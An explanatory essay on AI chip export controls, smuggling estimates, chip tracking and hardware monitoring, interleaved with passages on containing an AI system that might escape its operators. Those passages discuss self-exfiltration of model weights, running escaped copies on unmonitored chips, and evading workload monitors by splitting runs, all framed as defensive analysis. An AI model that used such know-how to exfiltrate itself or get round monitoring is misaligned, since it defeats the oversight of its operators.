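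Weaker chips also use far more memory for the same arithmetic. An H20 carries 96 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 carries 80, so the 13,300 H20s would contain eight times as much as the 2,000 H100s. This worsens the memory shortage for a country that can make dies but not enough memory, though it isn't a problem for a company buying finished chips from Nvidia.

### Training at several sites

A developer can also combine chips, including rented ones, in different places, but the sites must keep their copies of the model in agreement. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to all the parameters after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the computation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle 94% of the time.

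The solution is to exchange corrections less often. Each site trains its own copy for, say, 500 steps, and then the sites combine the results. The chips then work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and wait for only 160 seconds, or about 3% of the time. The company Prime Intellect used this kind of method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents.

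INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixtieth of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. Larger runs are harder because the copies of the model diverge while each site trains alone, and combining them can give a worse model than ordinary training would with the same compute. Every site also needs enough memory for the whole model. The method only lets a developer pool chips that it already has or can rent.

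An AI system that had escaped its operators could run copies of itself at several sites much more easily than it could train across them. Separate copies can do useful work without exchanging data, while training needs large, regular data transfers and machines that stay available for weeks.

### Data from other models

A developer that lacks good human-written text can have a model write some. This *synthetic data* can also replace compute, because a model learns faster from clear, relevant examples than from ordinary web pages. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains in AI to better data, including synthetic data. One of his examples is Phi, a series of small Microsoft models trained partly on textbook-style material that larger models wrote.

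Some of the measured gain comes from choosing to give up knowledge that nobody tests and few users would miss. Millidge suspects that Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Alibaba's later and much stronger Qwen3. Good data is also expensive. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion.

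Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. For example, a developer can generate a million solutions to programming exercises and keep the ones that pass their tests. But a model can't invent a reliable measurement of how a new virus behaves. Controls on unpublished laboratory data are therefore harder to get around with synthetic data than controls on programming exercises or general textbooks.

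With *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's measured ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. As Epoch AI notes, the 3% excludes the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself make the small model better than the one it imitates. This may be one reason followers with far fewer chips can stay only months behind the leaders, yet rarely overtake them.

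A company can refuse to let competitors collect its model's answers, as American developers have begun to do. It can't do this once it has released the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model privately and collect as many answers as they like.

Both methods create problems for a contained system whose developer filtered its training data. A synthetic textbook written by an unfiltered model may contain the facts that the filter removed, so the developer has to filter the textbook too. A system that can save another model's answers and train on them would keep what it learned even after its operator closed the connection to that model. Preventing the system from changing its own parameters stops it from training on the answers, though it could still reread any it had saved.

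### Do controls build up a rival industry?

Some critics argue that export controls are self-defeating because they push the restricted country to make its own chips. The best-known is Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors more drive and government support. On this view, each lost sale gives a company such as Huawei money for research and more developers who write software for its chips. If this continues long enough, China will no longer need American chips, and the United States will have lost both the sales and its leverage.

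Defenders of the export controls usually reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Its government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips. China has also restricted imports of some Nvidia chips that the US was willing to let it buy, which suggests that it would have favoured its own suppliers even without the controls.

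This reply shows that the controls didn't start the policy, but they may still have strengthened it. Whatever the government planned, a Chinese company that could buy as many H100s as it wanted had little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. The United States had restricted sales to the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei before 2022, so part of the earlier effort may have been a response to American pressure.

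Production figures are a better test than the dates, and so far they don't support the claim that the controls have backfired. Huawei needed about 1.9 million processor dies, allowing for losses in packaging, to make the Ascend chips it had finished by the end of 2025. The 2.9 million dies it got from TSMC could in principle have covered all of them. Most of the memory was foreign too. Huawei's growth up to that point is better explained by stockpiles and weak enforcement than by a new Chinese industry.

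Chinese production matters more in 2026, but it is still small compared with American production. In the earlier forecast of China's new compute for the year, Huawei supplies about a quarter, equivalent to 80,000 Nvidia B300s, or just over 1% of what American companies were on course to produce. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, at 1.5 million Huawei chips. If each did a third as much arithmetic as a B300, they would equal 500,000 B300s, or about 7% of the American figure.

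A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, as Nvidia describes. But restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools make it harder for them to supply those customers, as Huawei's memory shortage shows. The argument that controls are self-defeating is therefore strongest against a policy that bans chips but allows sales of chipmaking tools.

Nvidia could still be right in the long run. Restrictions on memory and tools also create customers for Chinese suppliers of both, and those industries take more than five years to build. If CXMT can supply memory for millions of top-end chips a year by the end of the decade, the controls will have delayed China but also helped to create a competitor. Whether the controls were worthwhile would depend on how the United States had used the time.

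A contained AI system can't build a chip industry, but its users can switch to another system. If employees find the approved system too slow or too restricted, some will paste their work into an outside model that their employer doesn't control. An operator who wants to keep them on the contained system has to leave it enough compute and data to be worth using.

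## How can a breach of the restrictions be detected?

Officials call moving controlled chips to someone who isn't allowed to have them *diversion*. Smugglers have to hide it, so every estimate of its scale is rough. A company that makes up for missing chips with better software, however, breaks no rule and can publish what it did.

### How much went unnoticed

One of the early estimates, from the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At 140,000, smuggling would have supplied about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

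The researchers extrapolated from known cases, using a model with two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies outside China buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from chip makers or server builders, and pass on some of them. The model draws a random value for each unknown, such as the number of these cloud companies and the size of their orders, and repeats the calculation many times, and the spread of the results gives the range.

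A cruder check gave a similar figure. CNAS found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that about 170,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. It calculated their combined computing power in two ways. It got about 530,000 H100-equivalents from court cases and news reports about chips leaving the legal supply chain, and about 700,000 from the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales. The agreement is encouraging, though both calculations used some of the same cases.

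The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1 million at 10%.

### The Megaspeed case

One of the largest suspected cases concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's list of equipment at Megaspeed's sites included only about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 chips is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that they went to China. They might, for instance, have been in storage or at a site missing from the list. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility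 that none reached China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By mid-November 2026 it had not announced any charges against Megaspeed.

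On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sending them goods covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason as a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not claim that any diversion had occurred.

No government has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that, after months of investigation, Malaysian officials had not found out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported any. Singapore is still investigating. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on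 the list, called that listing a mistake.

### Records of who owns each chip

Customs declarations, invoices and shipping documents are the oldest way to track goods, but they record only what a seller declares at a border. They don't expose false declarations or show what happens after delivery. CNAS reports that smugglers have labelled shipments of chips as tea or toys. Analysts can still look for unusual patterns in trade data, such as a country that suddenly imports far more chips than it could use while also exporting more to China.

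A *chip registry* would give each chip its own number and record every change of owner from the factory to the scrapyard. A registry would be easier to set up for advanced chips than for most goods because few factories make them. CNAS proposed that BIS require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would supply much of the registry's data.

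A registry shows where each chip is supposed to be. If an owner secretly sells a hundred chips, the registry will still list them at their old location until someone checks it against the machines.

### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

An inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a share q of a company's chips is missing and the inspector picks n registry entries at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

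P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a company has diverted 1% of its chips, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. Checking 300 raises this to 95%, and works about as well for a company with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, the inspector has to check about 3,000 to reach 95%.

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, checking ten chips at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing, but it would not have shown where the missing chips were.

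The inspector has to choose which chips to check using a complete list of those the company bought. Choosing from the racks would miss any chips that are elsewhere. The company also mustn't know in advance which chips will be checked. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives describes smugglers who knew that an inspection was coming and passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. A serial number on a label is therefore poor evidence. The inspector can instead identify a chip using a secret key that its manufacturer built in, which is much harder to copy.

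Inspections also take a lot of labour, and a company can move chips out the day after a visit. Checks that run over the network can cover the time between visits.

### Where is the chip?

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known address, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

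distance in km ≤ 300 × round trip in milliseconds / 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space and cables seldom run straight.

Whether that is good enough depends on where the landmark is. Mainland China and the island of Hainan are more than 1,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds can't be in either place. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. To show that it isn't in China, a chip there would have to respond to a local landmark within about a millisecond, which requires a very direct connection.

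A chip's owner can delay its answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so the check can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is in China. A slow or missing answer could mean that someone has moved the chip, that the network is busy, or that the server is switched off. The proof also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a computer near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place.

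Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks on GPUs are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a GPU is in, but not in places like the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is less than 20 miles from the centre of Singapore.

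Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays at its registered location. Detecting this requires checks on cloud customers or information about the work the chip is doing.

### Power and heat

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a lot of electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat. Electricity companies already meter the power, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat from above. Inspectors can use a site's power draw to estimate roughly how many chips it holds.

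Power readings can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware, found no published figures on how often power readings would misidentify other work as AI training.

These methods also cannot detect small sites. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, a small fraction of what a modern AI data centre draws. The three dozen H100s that can run one copy of a model draw less than 50 kilowatts.

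### What the chip can report about its work

A chip's own measurements are the most direct evidence of what it is doing. An H100 already measures the operations it performs, the data it moves and the power it draws. Software can compare these readings with the patterns typical of AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

Even a classifier that is 95% accurate would raise mostly false alarms if forbidden work is rare. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are forbidden training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Staff would have to look more closely at each flagged job.

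The 95% figure also comes from customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on disguised work. A customer could make training look like something else, or split it among several providers. Ansari gives the example of a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations, about the amount used to train BLOOM, divided into 58 runs of 10²² each. Each provider would see only a small job, and they could detect the larger run only by comparing records.

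A developer could instead prove how it trained a model. During training, the software would regularly save the model's parameters and a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether they led to the same parameters. Nobody has yet made this method both secure and efficient enough for a regulator to rely on. It also covers only the training runs that a developer declares, so inspectors would still need to know about all of the developer's chips.

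### How ready are these tools?

Ansari rated each of the 20 mechanisms on its most advanced version publicly documented by April 2026. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage records | Usable now | Each covers only one provider |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Takes many staff and can't run continuously |
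| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative customers | Untested against disguise |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering but no new research | Secret sales leave it out of date |
| Location checks by software | Needs engineering but no new research | Can't show who is using the chip |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
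| Proof of what a training run did | Needs research | Not yet secure and efficient |
| Off-switch inside the chip | Needs research | Takes years to design and install |
| Training runs that need several governments' approval | Speculative | No prototype |

Most of the tools that are ready to use depend on the inspected company's cooperation. The tools that two rival governments would want before trusting a treaty are mostly still in research.

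It is hard to count a chip's operations securely. Using the H100's existing counters would be cheapest, but they were designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. One proposal would spread about 10,000 tiny locks across the chip, each made of 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But each lock might be too small to include proper protection against tampering. Another proposal would pass everything that enters or leaves the chip through a single guard processor in a sealed case. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

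No design would keep out a government with a specialised laboratory. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later, like a broken seal on a container of nuclear material, because altering chips one at a time is too slow for a cluster of thousands. This argument is weaker for a single AI system, since one copy needs only a few dozen chips and a laboratory might well alter that many. Ansari considers a backdoor added at the factory more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

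### How quickly could monitored chips replace the rest?

If manufacturers built monitoring into every new chip, the old ones would soon make up a small share of the total. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the old chips all stay in use. After t years, the unmonitored share is

1 / 2.5ᵗ

The share is 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the share after two years would be 44%.

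Chips made before monitoring starts would remain unmonitored, however. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If monitoring of new chips had started then, the total two years later would be 125 million, and the older chips would make up 16% of it, less any that had broken down. They would matter little to a government that wants to watch the largest training runs, since the leading developers use the newest chips, but they could run hundreds of thousands of escaped copies of an AI system.

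The calculation also starts when the first monitored chips ship. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counting, and that the technology would take another four years to spread widely enough. In the meantime, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, and a rule that binds only today's few manufacturers would then cover less of the market.

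Software could start much sooner, because owners can install it on chips they already have.

### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026 the United States was close to making some kind of chip tracking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to add the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

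The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require, within a year, a way of checking whether advanced chips sent abroad have ended up somewhere forbidden. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the March version, under which software, firmware, hardware or "periodic on-site audits" could all qualify; location tracking isn't prescribed. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that "periodic" allows visits on a predictable schedule. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the March version also doesn't require remote off-switches, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

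The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, remembers Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

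### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional monitoring service, which later became Fleet Intelligence, that could help detect breaches. A small open-source program on each server sends readings from the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for *neoclouds* outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did.

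TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and can also cryptographically confirm a chip's identity on the two newer generations. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how an audit will establish a chip's location. It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

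Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if they were all B300s, they would make up less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A smuggler has no reason to install the program. It is most useful to an honest company that wants to prove where its chips are, and it helps investigators only if they treat a registered chip's failure to report as a reason to visit.

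### Privacy, security and cost

Companies that rent chips want to keep their work private, and a record of their jobs could reveal a new product months before its launch. The simplest way to protect their privacy is to collect less information. A location check needs only the chip's response time, and a cloud provider can report how many hours of computing a customer used without looking at the customer's data. More detailed checks could use the protected area already built into the H100 chip, which can confirm a fact about a program without revealing the program. In the versions Ansari reviewed, this area couldn't protect a job running on several chips, so it couldn't cover a large training run. He also doubts that any design can provide both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

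China objects on security grounds. Its cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain *backdoors*, hidden means of access that the American government could use. Nvidia denies that they do, and software experts told Reuters that a company can verify a chip's location without making the chip less secure, according to The Decoder. Customers can read the open-source program's code, which helps address this concern, but they can't inspect Nvidia's own service in the same way.

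Foreign governments have more reason to worry about an off-switch than about a location check. Wccftech reports that Nvidia says its software has no off-switch. For chips that do have one, some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses it, but nobody has worked out the details.

Cost is a weak objection to location checks. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, while Megaspeed alone imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Inspections and new chip designs cost far more than such a network. Companies would also have to pay staff to answer false alarms, and might lose customers who preferred an untracked supplier.

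### From an alert to an action

Detecting a breach helps contain it only if someone with the authority and means to act responds. The table compares three smuggling cases with an alert from a contained AI system.

| Case | Activity or first suspicion | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed (diversion not established) | Investigation opened in 2024 | BIS blacklisted the company in November 2026 | About two to three years |
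| $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | Smuggling began in October 2024 | Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025 | About 14 months |
| 917 servers in Singapore (charges not proven) | Last purchase in February 2025 | Prosecutors charged the buyers' director in November 2026 | About 21 months |
| Contained system contacts a forbidden address | Network monitor sends an alert | Operator disconnects the system | Minutes, if staff are ready |

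The figures on the $160 million network come from Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and those on the servers from Tom's Hardware.

Smuggling cases take so long partly because investigators need evidence that will stand up in court, and it often has to come from several countries. They are also short of money. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. A bill that has passed the Senate would help by paying informants 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. It would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

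Even a firm response may not recover the chips a company already has. Blacklisting Megaspeed restricts only its future purchases, and it may not stop those. Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports criticism from Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls. He said that BIS had left out a provision covering chips made abroad, so Megaspeed could still buy some of them. Most advanced AI chips are made abroad, in Taiwan.

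Some proposed hardware would link the detection of a breach to a response. A chip with an expiring licence would shut down by itself if its owner failed a check, and a throttle could slow a chip while people investigate.

The operator of a contained system can detect a breach and stop it today, because it controls both the monitoring and the machines. Suppose the system starts to send a 200-gigabyte copy of its model to an unknown address over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which takes about 27 minutes. If a monitor raises the alarm and an engineer disconnects the system within five minutes, less than a fifth of the model will have left, which is not enough to run it. If the engineer takes half an hour to find a manager who can approve the disconnection, the whole copy will be gone. The operator would then have to search the world for the few dozen chips running it, using the same slow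 methods that investigators use to find smuggled chips.

The staff on duty therefore need permission to disconnect the system first and explain later. An automatic cut-off is faster, but it stops useful work with every false alarm. With five false alarms a day and ten minutes to clear each one, the system would lose 50 minutes a day, or about 3.5% of its working time. Many companies could accept that, but a hospital that relied on the system in emergencies would need a backup.

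Some acts, such as deleting a set of backups, are over in seconds, before any alert can help.
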